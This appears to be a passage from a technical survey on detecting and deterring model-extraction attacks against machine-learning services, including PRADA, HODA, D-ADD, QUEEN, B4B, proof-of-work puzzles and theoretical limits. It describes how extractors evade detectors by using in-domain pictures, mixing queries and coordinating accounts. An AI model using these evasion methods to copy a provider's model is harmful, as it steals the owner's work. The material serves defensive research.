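|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 70 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 | |
| Benign client | 66 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 0.0005 |
| Extractor | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 1.78 |

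The team's actual threshold for the CIFAR10 classifier, with five copies and 100 queries, was 0.044.

They also ran PRADA and VarDetect on the same attacks. The two columns for altered pictures show Papernot's method and a variant of it, and the two for photographs show extractors who drew on CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, collections of small pictures with other classes:

| Detector | Queries seen | Benign clients flagged | Altered pictures | Altered, variant | CIFAR100 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs |
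|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA, 5 copies | 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 50 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| HODA, 11 copies | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

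In its own paper, VarDetect caught ImageNet photographs within 100 queries, but it needed several times as many in this comparison. CIFAR100 pictures look much like CIFAR10 pictures, which makes the extractor harder to detect. The comparison also comes from the paper that proposed HODA, which had to choose a threshold for VarDetect because VarDetect has no procedure for setting one.

HODA's detection rates are impressive, since 100 queries are only 0.2% of the 50,000 the extractors planned to send. Its false-positive rates are less impressive. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set each threshold at the largest distance among 40,000 sequences of CIFAR10 test pictures, then simulated 10,000 benign clients with other pictures from the same test set, so hardly any of these clients could have looked unusual. In an additional experiment, benign clients sent pictures of the same kinds of object from another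 collection, and the team described HODA's performance as decent.

The method also takes more computation, because each query goes through five or eleven networks instead of the one an undefended service uses. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that the networks can run at the same time, so the client doesn't wait longer, but the provider still has to run them all.

### Judging one query or a whole account

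Every detector so far needs a history for each account, and attackers can keep each history short by spreading their queries across coordinated accounts. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring each query separately and storing nothing. It hides part of a picture and uses a network to fill in the missing part. The network was trained only on the original model's training pictures, so it makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones.

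This didn't work for altered versions of real pictures, which the network reconstructed almost as well as the real ones. Xie and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on reconstructed pictures. For an ordinary picture, the original model and the second classifier usually agree. For a picture with carefully chosen alterations, they often don't, because the reconstruction loses some of the alterations. The suspicion score for a picture *x* with reconstruction *x̂* combines both signals:

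*S*(*x*) = α‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + (1 − α)‖*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x̂*)‖²

Here *F* is the original model, *G* is the second classifier, and α sets the balance between them.

On handwritten digits, a threshold that caught 95% of queries from a photograph-based extractor wrongly flagged 1.3% of benign requests. On CIFAR10 it flagged 44% of benign requests, and 57% for altered pictures. The two rival methods the team tested did worse, but no service could refuse nearly half of its customers' requests.

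A service can avoid most of the errors made on single queries by judging many queries together. Suppose a detector flags 44% of benign requests and 95% of an extractor's. Out of 100 queries, a benign client would have about 44 flagged and an extractor about 95. If the service acts only on accounts with at least 70 flags, it will almost never confuse the two. This assumes that flags on a client's benign requests are independent of each other, which isn't quite true. A client with a poor camera sends unusual pictures all day, and collecting more of them makes the service more confident that the client is an extractor.

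*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returned to judging whole accounts. Its defence, D-ADD, uses features, the numbers an image classifier calculates just before it chooses a class. For each class, the provider stores the average features of the training pictures and how these features vary. D-ADD calculates the same statistics for a client's most recent queries (8 to 256 in the experiments) and measures how far they are from the stored ones for each class.

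With only one feature, the distance for a class is

*d* = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation in the training data and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the client's queries. If the "cat" feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, a client whose cats have a mean of 10.5 and the same spread gets a distance of 0.25. An extractor whose supposed cats have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 4 gets 9 + 4 = 13. D-ADD weights each class by its share of the queries. A client with 48 cats at a distance of 0.25 and 16 dogs at 1.25 therefore has a total score of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.5.

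Measuring each class separately helps customers with narrow interests. If a customer sends only pictures of trucks, their mix of features differs greatly from that of the full training data, but the pictures resemble the truck pictures in that data. Mei and colleagues tried a version that didn't separate the classes, and it did badly on clients who used only a few classes.

The team set the threshold to classify 95% of one group of queries correctly and reported the error rate on the other group. When benign clients sent test pictures from the model's own dataset, the error rate was zero for four classifiers and 11.1% for the fifth. When the pictures came from a different source or covered only some of the classes, it ranged from 1.1% to 14.5%. The paper describes benign queries as the positive class. Read literally, this means the error rate is the share of malicious queries that got through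 when 95% of benign ones passed. PRADA did no better than chance on two of the five classifiers in the same test.

When D-ADD flags an account, it returns random labels instead of blocking the account. This spoils an extractor's training data without alerting the extractor. Against an extractor with photographs, it reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR10 surrogate from 87.1% to 10.3%, about the same as random guessing. The original model lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on its own test pictures. But a benign client flagged by mistake would also receive random labels and might act on them.

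| Detector | What it measures | Queries before a decision | False positives | Extractors' queries in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Distances between a client's own queries | 120 to 5,560 | 0–0.6% of 50-query stretches | Random, altered |
| VarDetect | Distance from the training data after compression | 100 | 0.09–0.15% of clients, in HODA's tests | Random, altered, photographs |
| HODA | How late in training the model settled on its answers | 50 to 200 | 0.01–0.02% of clients | Altered, photographs |
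| SAME | Errors in reconstructing a picture | 1 | 0–58% of requests, when catching 95% of malicious ones | Altered, photographs, generated |
| D-ADD | Distance from the training data, class by class | 8 to 256 | Errors on 0–14.5% of queries in one group, with 95% of the other right | Photographs, generated |

The false-positive rates are hard to compare because the papers count different things. Even a rate of 0.1% of clients may be high for a service with millions of them.

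### Extractors with the right pictures

All the detectors that compare queries with the training data depend on extractors having worse pictures than customers do. Mei and colleagues call this a fundamental assumption and think the problem can't be solved without it. An extractor who sends natural pictures from the right domain looks like a customer, because each query is one that a customer could have sent.

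Such a client may still want to copy the model if its samples have no labels, though researchers who build detectors usually reply that it would have no reason to. Mei and colleagues, for example, write that stealing becomes unnecessary for someone with enough samples from the original training distribution. But a hospital may have 100,000 retina scans in its archive and nobody to diagnose them all. If it sends them to another company's classifier to get the labels, the provider sees only a hospital submitting scans.

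Several teams tested defenses against extractors who have a limited supply of ordinary pictures and mix them with unusual ones to avoid detection. VarDetect caught such clients, with one exception, when 15% of their queries were unusual, but on the clothing classifier it missed them at 5%. HODA caught most of them, but only after more queries than usual. When the model being copied was the CIFAR10 classifier and 90% of the queries were ordinary, HODA failed even after 4,000 queries.

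These papers treat the ordinary queries as extra work for the extractor, who has to send ten queries for each one that serves the attack if 90% of them are ordinary. But the service answers the ordinary queries too, and a correct answer about a picture from the right domain is a better training example than an answer about a random photograph. An extractor with more pictures from the right domain therefore has less need for random photographs.

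Mei and colleagues' own experiment makes this visible. They gave an extractor a small number of pictures from the right domain and let it mix them with photographs from elsewhere. They then compared the resulting surrogate with one trained on the answers to the good pictures alone:

| Original's task | Good pictures | Mixture, no defence | Mixture, with D-ADD | Good pictures alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
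| Digits | 600 | 98.6% | 24.8% | 88.8% |
| Clothing | 600 | 76.2% | 18.6% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 5,000 | 89.3% | 25.9% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 9.4% | 36.6% |
| Flowers | 500 | 85.9% | 15.9% | 61.2% |

The paper counts this as a success for D-ADD because the extractor gains nothing by adding the other photographs. That is fair, and the extractor does lose between 10 and 25 percentage points under the defence. But the last column shows what an extractor can still achieve by sending only the good pictures. The paper assumes these look benign, so D-ADD would normally leave the answers to them intact.

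Better training methods reduce the number of good pictures an extractor has to send. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the extractor copying a house-number model needed only 250. All of them came from the original model's training set, so a detector that compares queries with the training data would have found a perfect match.

Atli and colleagues warned in 2019 that a more realistic extractor than the one in *Knockoff Nets* could copy complex models and evade the known defences. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that extractors send unusual queries increasingly unreliable. They protect the model with an ensemble of distilled models, which doesn't require detecting the extractor. Theorists have proved that, for some models, no efficient test of the queries can tell an extractor from a customer if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

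Improving the measurement won't remove this objection, because an extractor with ordinary pictures produces no deviation to detect, but it can make extraction harder for those who lack such pictures. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also compared the features of queries with those of the training data, and needed only 50 queries to raise an alarm. It found extractors who had spread their queries across accounts by checking whether different accounts deviated from the training data in similar ways.

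The protection a detector gives depends on how hard it is to find unlabelled examples that look like ordinary queries. Retina scans are difficult to get outside medicine, so a detector that forces an extractor to use them is a serious obstacle. A detector gives much less protection to a model that reads house numbers, because anyone with a camera can photograph them.

These methods are also harder to apply to language models. PRADA can work with any kind of input that has a suitable measure of distance, and Juuti and colleagues suggest measures for sound and malware. But the customers of a traffic-sign classifier all send pictures of traffic signs, while those of a general-purpose language model ask about almost anything, so few questions would look out of place. An extractor can easily write plausible ones or have another model write them.

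## Measuring what a client has learned so far, and charging for it

A service can also estimate how much a client has learned from its answers so far, and use this running total to decide how to treat the next query. As the total rises, the service can warn the model's owner, make the answers less accurate, charge more for them, or require the client to use more computing time to get them. The service can apply the same rule to every client, so it doesn't have to judge whether a client's queries look normal, as it does with PRADA and the other distribution tests. Extractors get worse terms because they have learned more.

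### Counting coverage instead of queries

Suppose a service sorts pictures into 4,096 groups, so that similar pictures usually fall into the same group, and keeps a list of the groups each client has used. Two clients send 1,000 pictures each. One is a factory that checks photographs of its own circuit boards for defects, and its pictures fall into only 200 groups. The other is an extractor whose pictures are equally likely to fall into any of the 4,096 groups.

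When *N* pictures fall at random into *m* equally likely groups, they use on average

*m* × (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*N*)

of them. This gives 199 groups for the factory and 887 for the extractor:

| | Factory | Extractor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Groups used | 199 | 887 |
| Share of all groups | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| Queries answered under a limit of 15% of groups | all | about 666 |

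A plain limit of 666 queries would have stopped the extractor just as early, but it would have stopped the factory too. Under the coverage limit, the factory can keep sending pictures of circuit boards for years, because it never uses more than 200 groups.

The limit works here because the extractor needs varied queries and the factory doesn't. Researchers have tried several quantities that might rise with how much a client can learn, but the most revealing queries by one measure aren't always the most revealing by another.

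### A stand-in for the client's copy

The provider has the same queries and answers as the client, so it can estimate how much the client has learned by training a surrogate model on them. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues designed a monitor that does this in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017), where MLaaS means machine learning as a service. The cloud company hosting the model runs the monitor, which warns the model's owner when a client has learned too much about the model.

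The team tested it on decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions such as "is the income above $40,000?" Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which gives the class. The monitor trains its own tree on a client's queries and answers. It then runs a validation set, a sample of labelled records from the owner, through this tree to see how well the leaves separate the classes. The measure is entropy, which describes how mixed a group is:

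*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the group that belongs to class *i*. A group divided evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a group with only one class has an entropy of 0. A tree's information gain is the entropy of the whole validation set minus the average entropy of its leaves, weighted by their size. The client's extraction status compares two gains:

status = 100 × (gain of the monitor's tree) / (gain of the original tree)

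Suppose a validation set has 50 repaid loans and 50 defaults, and the original tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1. The monitor's tree has two leaves, one with 45 repaid loans and 5 defaults and the other with 5 repaid loans and 45 defaults. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 and the status is 53%, although this tree classifies 90% of the loans correctly. If the leaves were split 30 to 20, the tree would classify 60% of them correctly and the status would be only 3%. An owner who wants a warning before a copy reaches 90% accuracy would have to set the threshold near 50%.

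Storing every query and retraining the trees can take a lot of memory and computation, so the team also designed a lighter version. For each leaf of the original tree, it keeps only the smallest and largest value of each feature that the client has sent, which together define a box. The status is the share of each class's volume that the client's boxes fill, weighted by how common the class is. This measure is crude because two queries at opposite corners of a leaf produce a box that fills the whole leaf. But with ten features, queries that span 80% of the leaf's range in every feature fill only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of it. The method also can't handle features without a numerical scale, such as occupation.

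The experiments used four trees hosted by BigML, including one that predicted a US state from tax records and one that predicted how people like their steak. The extractors sent either random queries or a more efficient sequence that Tramèr and colleagues had designed for decision trees. Early in the efficient attack, the first version of the monitor reported a higher status than the accuracy of the extractor's copy justified. This happened because the monitor's tree learned from every query, while the attack traced one leaf at a time and ignored whatever else its queries revealed. The monitor erred on the safe side, since the extractor could have trained the same tree.

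The monitor can also estimate how much several accounts would have learned if they pooled their answers. Checking every set of five among ten accounts would require 252 trees, so the team used a greedy search that requires only 40. It starts with the account with the highest status, then repeatedly adds whichever account raises the combined status most. When ten extractors had sent 1,000 queries each, the less computationally demanding version of the monitor gave a status of 28% for the best single account, 51% for three accounts and 69% for five. These figures don't show that the accounts are connected, since five unrelated customers could also have learned 69% of a model between them.

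Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only extractors, so their results don't include a false-positive rate, and they left neural networks to later work. A monitor for a deep network would have to train a network for each client, and train it as well as the extractor does. MixMatch, the method Jagielski and colleagues used on house numbers, learns from unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones, so a monitor that used ordinary training would badly underestimate the progress of an extractor who used MixMatch.

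### Sensitivity scores and answers that reverse learning

*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scores each query when it arrives, which avoids training a copy for every client. It protects image classifiers that return full probabilities. Before opening the service, the provider trains a small network that turns the classifier's features for each picture into a point on a flat map, with pictures of the same class close together. For each class, the provider stores the centre of its training pictures' points and their average distance from that centre, *d̄*. The circle of radius *d̄* around the centre is the class's sensitive region.

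The sensitivity of a query at distance *D* from the centre is

*s* = ½ erfc((*D* − *d̄*)/*d̄*),

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls smoothly from 2 to 0. The sensitivity is 0.92 at the centre, 0.76 halfway to the edge of the region, 0.5 at the edge and 0.08 at twice that distance. The idea is that typical pictures teach a surrogate the most. In a test on handwritten digits, models trained on the quarter of pictures nearest the centres were more accurate than models trained on the same number from the farthest quarter.

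QUEEN then adds up the sensitivities within each class. It treats every counted query as a small circle of radius *r* and ignores a query that lies within *r* of an earlier one, so that near-copies don't use up the budget. The total for a class is

(*r*²/*d̄*²) × Σ *s*²,

which is roughly the share of the sensitive region that the client has explored. If *r* is one twentieth of *d̄*, a query halfway to the edge adds 0.0025 × 0.76² = 0.00144. A client whose counted queries all had that sensitivity would pass a limit of 0.2, the one in the main experiments, after 139 of them.

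While a client's total is below the limit, QUEEN returns the true probabilities for queries inside the sensitive region. Once the total passes the limit, it starts to return false probabilities that are meant to make a surrogate worse. Queries outside the region don't count towards the total, but QUEEN alters their probabilities from the start, as much as it can without changing the most likely class.

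The false probabilities are the "query unlearning" in the paper's title. During training, a surrogate compares its own probabilities with those in the answer and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. Suppose it gives a picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog, while the original gives 90% and 10%. A true answer would push the surrogate's probability for "cat" up from 60% towards 90%. To push it down by the same amount, the service returns

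false answer = 2 × (surrogate's probabilities) − (true probabilities),

which is 2 × 60% − 90% = 30% for "cat" and 2 × 40% − 10% = 70% for "dog".

The provider can't see the extractor's surrogate, so it trains several small models on separate parts of its own data and uses the average of their probabilities instead. The formula can give impossible results, such as a negative probability, in which case QUEEN looks for valid probabilities that match the direction of the formula's result as closely as possible.

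Chen and colleagues tested this against extractors who sent 50,000 ordinary photographs unrelated to the original's task. Some trained on the probabilities as they received them, some kept only the most likely class, and others first tried to reconstruct the true probabilities. The last column gives the best result of any attack using the photographs:

| Original's task | Original | Original with QUEEN | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate from QUEEN's probabilities | Surrogate from labels only | Best surrogate under QUEEN |
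|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR10 | 92.7% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| Birds | 82.4% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 0.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |
| General objects (Caltech) | 86.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 69.4% | 72.4% |

An extractor who relied on the probabilities got a surrogate no more accurate than guessing. But QUEEN lowered the accuracy of the best attack's surrogate by only about three percentage points on CIFAR10, and by between 8 and 11 on the other tasks. The best surrogate was still less accurate under QUEEN than under any of the seven other defences tested, all of which also change the answers. However, most of those defences left the original model's accuracy unchanged, while QUEEN reduced it by between 1.7 and 3.7 points.

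The surrogates trained on labels did well because QUEEN's labels were mostly correct, as they must be for the service to be useful to benign clients. Returning wrong labels more often would hinder extractors who ignore the probabilities, but it would also harm every customer who has passed the limit.

The paper also gives a formula for the number of true answers a provider can allow if it doesn't want a surrogate's error rate to fall below *ε*. The number is ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²), where *δ* is the accepted risk of failure. For an error rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, this is 738 answers. But the house-number surrogate trained with MixMatch had an error rate of 4.2% after only 250 answers. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a number of examples that is enough to estimate a model's error rate reliably. The inequality doesn't show that a model trained on fewer examples must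 be bad, so a provider shouldn't rely on the formula to set a limit.

### Noise that grows with coverage

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, applied a coverage budget to encoders. Given a picture, an encoder returns a representation, a long list of numbers (2,048 for one encoder in the tests) that describes the picture's content. Customers use these lists to train small classifiers of their own. The lists contain much more information than the label or few probabilities a classifier returns, which makes encoders easier to copy than classifiers.

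B4B uses locality-sensitive hashing to assign each representation to one of 4,096 groups, called buckets. A simple version of this hashing draws 12 random planes through the space of representations and records which side of each plane a representation falls on. With two possible sides for each plane, there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible buckets, and similar representations tend to land in the same one. For each client, the service only has to store which buckets the client's representations have landed in.

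It then adds random noise to each representation. If *c* is the share of buckets the client has filled, the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = λ × ((α/λ)^(*c*/β) − 1),

where α is the amount of noise the provider wants at a coverage of β, and a small λ keeps the curve almost flat until then. The team set α to 1, β to 0.8 and λ to one millionth. At 30% coverage, σ is about 0.0002. It rises to 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. Customers' classifiers fell to random guessing when σ was about 0.5, which this formula reaches at a coverage of 76%.

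The team chose these settings by measuring how quickly different collections of pictures filled the buckets. Pictures for a single task, such as reading house numbers or recognising clothes, filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. ImageNet pictures, which an extractor might use, filled 80% after around 100,000. Perfectly even queries, like those of the extractor in the earlier example, would have filled 80% after only about 6,600. Real pictures take more queries because many of them fall into the same buckets.

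B4B also transforms the representations differently for each account, for instance by shuffling the numbers into a different order. This hardly affects a customer with one account, because the order stays the same and their classifier learns from it as easily as from the original. But somebody who combines the answers of two accounts gets lists in which the same position means different things. To translate one account's lists into the other's, they have to send some of the same pictures through both, which uses up queries.

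The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that used the original encoder or a copy of it. The extractors queried it with ImageNet pictures:

| Client | Queries | CIFAR10 | House numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign, no defence | whole task | 90.4% | 75.5% |
| Benign, B4B | whole task | 90.2% | 75.0% |
| Extractor, no defence | 50,000 | 65.2% | 63.1% |
| Extractor, B4B | 50,000 | 35.7% | 19.7% |
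| Extractor, no defence | 100,000 | 68.1% | 61.5% |
| Extractor, B4B | 100,000 | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| Extractor with two accounts, B4B | 2 × 50,000 | 39.6% | 23.4% |
| Extractor with six accounts, B4B | 6 × 16,700 | 26.6% | 24.3% |

Benign clients lost almost no accuracy under B4B. In a comparison by the same team, adding the same noise to everybody's answers worked much worse. Enough noise to reduce the CIFAR10 accuracy of a 50,000-query copy to 36.3%, about as low as B4B did, also reduced the benign client's accuracy from 90.4% to 65.1%.

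The protection was weaker for simple tasks. Copies made under B4B still classified clothing with about 70% accuracy, compared with 89% for copies made without a defence. The protection also depended on the extractor's data, as a copy made under B4B scored 41.0% on CIFAR10 when the extractor used 100,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the internet, but 12.0% with ImageNet pictures.

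Dividing 100,000 queries between two accounts raised the CIFAR10 result from 12.0% to 39.6%, so the transformations didn't cancel the advantage of a second account. They did prevent further accounts from helping, because the extractor used 10,000 queries per account on translation. Ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would have had none left for copying the encoder, though an extractor who could make more than 100,000 queries in total would have some left over.

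A provider can choose stronger transformations, but they can make the representations less accurate for its customers. Turning the representations into strings of zeros and ones made them the hardest to translate between accounts, but reduced honest customers' accuracy on house numbers from 75.5% to 68.4%. The number of buckets and the amount of noise also need tuning. ImageNet queries filled all the buckets after around 50,000 queries when there were 256, but never filled more than 40% when there were 16,384. A second encoder, DINO, produced much larger numbers and needed 1,000 times as much noise. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning is difficult to automate.

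### Puzzles that get harder

A service can require clients to do extra computation for each answer without altering the answers. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require the client to solve a computing puzzle before the service releases an answer. The puzzle comes from Hashcash, a scheme for limiting abuse of online services. It uses a hash function, which scrambles any text into a fixed-length number. The server sends a string of characters, and the client has to find an ending for it that makes the hash of the whole string start with a certain number of binary zeros. The only known way to find one is trial and error. For *k* zeros, a client needs 2^*k* attempts on average, or about a thousand for 10 zeros and a million for 20, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

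The service sets the difficulty of the puzzle by estimating how much each answer reveals about the training data, using a method from privacy research called PATE. The provider divides its training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has these models vote on the client's picture. The experiments on digits and house numbers used 250 models. If 240 of them vote for "7" and 10 for "1", the answer hardly depends on any particular training record, since removing one record can change at most one vote. If the vote is 130 to 120, the answer depends much more on details of the data.

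PATE measures this by asking how often random noise in the vote counts would change the winner. This probability is roughly

½ Σ erfc((*n*\* − *n*ᵢ)/2σ),

where *n*\* is the number of votes for the winner, *n*ᵢ is the number for each other class, and σ is the amount of noise. With σ set to 10, as in the experiments on digits and house numbers, the result is 24% for the close vote and practically zero for the clear one. The service converts this into a privacy cost for the query, adds it to the client's total, and sets the puzzle as follows:

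1. From records of benign clients, it predicts what an ordinary client's total would be after the same number of queries.
2. It takes the difference *x* between the actual and the predicted total, ignoring the sign.
3. It sets the working time in proportion to 1.0075^*x*. A difference of 500 requires about 20 times as much work as a difference of 100.
4. It looks up how many zeros a puzzle needs to take that long.

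The results for house numbers and CIFAR10 show the total time each client needed. The last column is the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the answers, including the benign client's:

| Original's task | Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| House numbers | Benign | 24,000 | 833 s | 859 s | 1.03× | 95.6% |
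| House numbers | Unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s | 40× | 92.5% |
| House numbers | Generated pictures | 2 million | 68,355 s | 330,769 s | 4.8× | 95.3% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 8,000 | 278 s | 286 s | 1.03× | 97.2% |
| CIFAR10 | Benign | 9,000 | 148 s | 182 s | 1.2× | 65.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 s | 86,185 s | 174× | 87.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Generated pictures | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9× | 87.2% |
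| CIFAR10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 s | 163 s | 1.2× | 91.7% |

The puzzles made copying with unrelated photographs 40 to 174 times slower on these two tasks, and 289 times slower on handwritten digits. Benign clients waited at most 1.2 times as long. But extractors who used MixMatch on pictures of the right kind waited no longer per query than benign clients, and got the most accurate surrogates. In another test on handwritten digits, with a different leakage estimate, 100 queries were enough for a surrogate with 98.0% accuracy, and the puzzles added less than a third of a second to the total time.

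Dziedzic and colleagues also tested clients who chose queries with low leakage scores. These clients usually ended up with worse surrogates, because such queries tended to teach them less. The exception was an extractor who knew the exact score of every query. With the alternative estimate, this extractor's time for 25,000 photographs rose from 219 to only 254 seconds, compared with 247,506 seconds for one who chose at random. The surrogate was 88.3% accurate instead of 92.5%. The provider therefore has to keep the estimate secret, which the team thought feasible because calculating it requires the whole training set.

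A large multiplier also looks less impressive as an absolute time. Extracting the CIFAR10 model with unrelated photographs took 86,185 seconds, or about a day, on one computer. A hundred computers splitting the work equally could have done it in under 15 minutes. The delay may deter a student, but it would hardly matter to a company prepared to pay to train a large model. A provider could make the puzzles harder, but that would also delay benign clients with slow computers. The team acknowledges that faster hardware gives an advantage.

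The provider also needs extra computing time because it has to run the voting models. Answering 64 house-number queries took 2.17 seconds with the leakage estimate and 0.25 seconds without it.

Coordinated accounts are a problem because the working time grows exponentially with each account's total. Five accounts that each exceed the expected total by 100 need far less work per query than one account that exceeds it by 500. The team suggested setting the work for each query separately in such cases, so that the number of accounts wouldn't matter, but left this for future research.

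### When the total misjudges a client

QUEEN and the puzzles are based on opposite assumptions about which queries reveal the most. A clear, typical picture of a cat lies near the centre of its class, so QUEEN gives it a high sensitivity. The voting models all agree about the same picture, so under PATE its answer reveals almost nothing. There are reasons for both measures, since typical pictures are good training examples, and answers about unusual pictures depend more on the details of the original's training data. But only QUEEN's measure is directly about how well a surrogate will perform.

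The house-number results show that privacy cost can be a poor measure of what a client has learned. After 24,000 queries, the client with unrelated photographs had a total privacy cost of 15,656 and the benign client had 7,918, yet the benign client's answers produced the better surrogate. In practice the estimate mostly detects unusual pictures, so, like the tests of whether queries look ordinary, it can miss a client who copies the model using ordinary pictures.

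QUEEN's measure has the opposite drawback, because a loyal customer who sends clear, typical pictures explores the sensitive region faster than one who sends odd ones. If the totals never expire, that customer will eventually receive false probabilities. If they do expire, an extractor can wait for that to happen and then continue, as it can with a rate limit.

Coverage is a better measure when the extractor wants to copy everything the model can do. It is less useful against one who wants only the part that handles circuit boards, because their queries look exactly like those of a factory using the model on its circuit boards. The provider of an encoder may be able to accept losing that part, because it keeps its other customers.

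A benign client with broad needs is the more serious difficulty. A company that sorts stock photographs for newspapers would fill about as many buckets as an extractor querying with ImageNet pictures, and B4B would ruin the representations the company receives after around 100,000 queries. Dubiński and colleagues set a loose limit to allow for varied tasks, and found that queries for classifying 118 dog breeds, a more demanding task than CIFAR10, filled fewer buckets than queries from the full ImageNet collection. When they lowered β to 30%, even the CIFAR10 customer's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.1%.

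The problem would probably be worse for a general-purpose language model, which none of the four teams tested. A single customer might use it for contracts, programming and letters in the same week, and many such customers would exceed a coverage limit tight enough to hinder extractors.

Charging clients more would at least let them continue. Kesarwani and colleagues suggested pricing queries according to a client's extraction status, and Dubiński and colleagues list higher charges as an alternative to noise. The stock-photo company would then pay more for its varied queries but still get accurate representations. But an extractor could pay the same price, and would whenever the copy was worth more than that.

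## What can be proved about defences that watch queries

An experiment shows how a defence performs against the extractors its designers tested. A proof can also cover extractors nobody has thought of yet, but it needs assumptions about the model, the queries and the attacker's computing power. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer studied what can be proved about observational defences in general, including detectors such as PRADA.

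### Completeness and soundness

Karchmer calls a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a service that answers everyone is complete and one that answers no one is sound. Catching every extractor in tests, as HODA did in some experiments, does not prove that a defence is sound, because a sound defence must stop every efficient extractor, including those not yet designed. An extractor is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

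A fairly simple argument shows when a defence can have both properties. Suppose benign clients send random inputs of some kind, and the defence answers only clients whose queries resemble those inputs. An extractor then has to send similar inputs, so it ends up with a collection of random examples and the model's answers to them. If no efficient algorithm can learn the model from any collection the defence would accept, the extractor can't copy the model.

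Learning from random examples is a standard theoretical problem called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner must find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right on new examples. Karchmer's argument assumes that PAC learning is hard on average for the class of models, because an owner gains nothing if only a few specially constructed models are hard to learn.

That assumption is hard for a company selling a trained model to justify, because its own training algorithm learned the model from examples. The company may have had far more data than an extractor can collect, but that advantage is not the kind of hardness the proof requires.

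### Queries that no efficient test can recognise

The argument also fails if an extractor can choose useful queries that look random but aren't. Whether this is possible depends on the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem.

A function of four bits might use a secret list of positions, say the first, third and fourth. It returns 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. The input 1010 has two ones there, so the answer is 0, and 0110 has one, so the answer is 1. Each answer gives an equation about the secret list, and anybody with enough equations can solve for it.

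Now suppose the input has 100 bits and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. About a tenth of the equations are false, and the learner doesn't know which. The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm can find the secret from random inputs and noisy answers like these. It is unproven, but cryptographers have built encryption schemes on it.

The problem becomes easy if the learner can choose the inputs. An input with a 1 in the first position and 0s elsewhere tests only that position, and the learner can repeat the query several times and take the majority answer. But a random 100-bit input has about 50 ones, so a detector would spot these queries immediately.

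In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed that a learner can sometimes choose its queries without an observer being able to tell. They imagined a biologist whose experiments anyone can watch, but who wants to be the only one to learn from them. The learner combines each useful query with a mask, a string of bits that looks random but comes from a learning parity with noise (LPN) problem whose solution only the learner knows. An observer who could distinguish the masked queries from random ones would have solved the LPN problem. The learner can use the solution to interpret the answers.

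The definition of covert learning requires that an efficient program with access only to random examples be able to imitate all the queries and answers the observer sees, so well that no efficient test can distinguish the imitation from the real thing. The observer therefore learns nothing about the model that random examples wouldn't have revealed.

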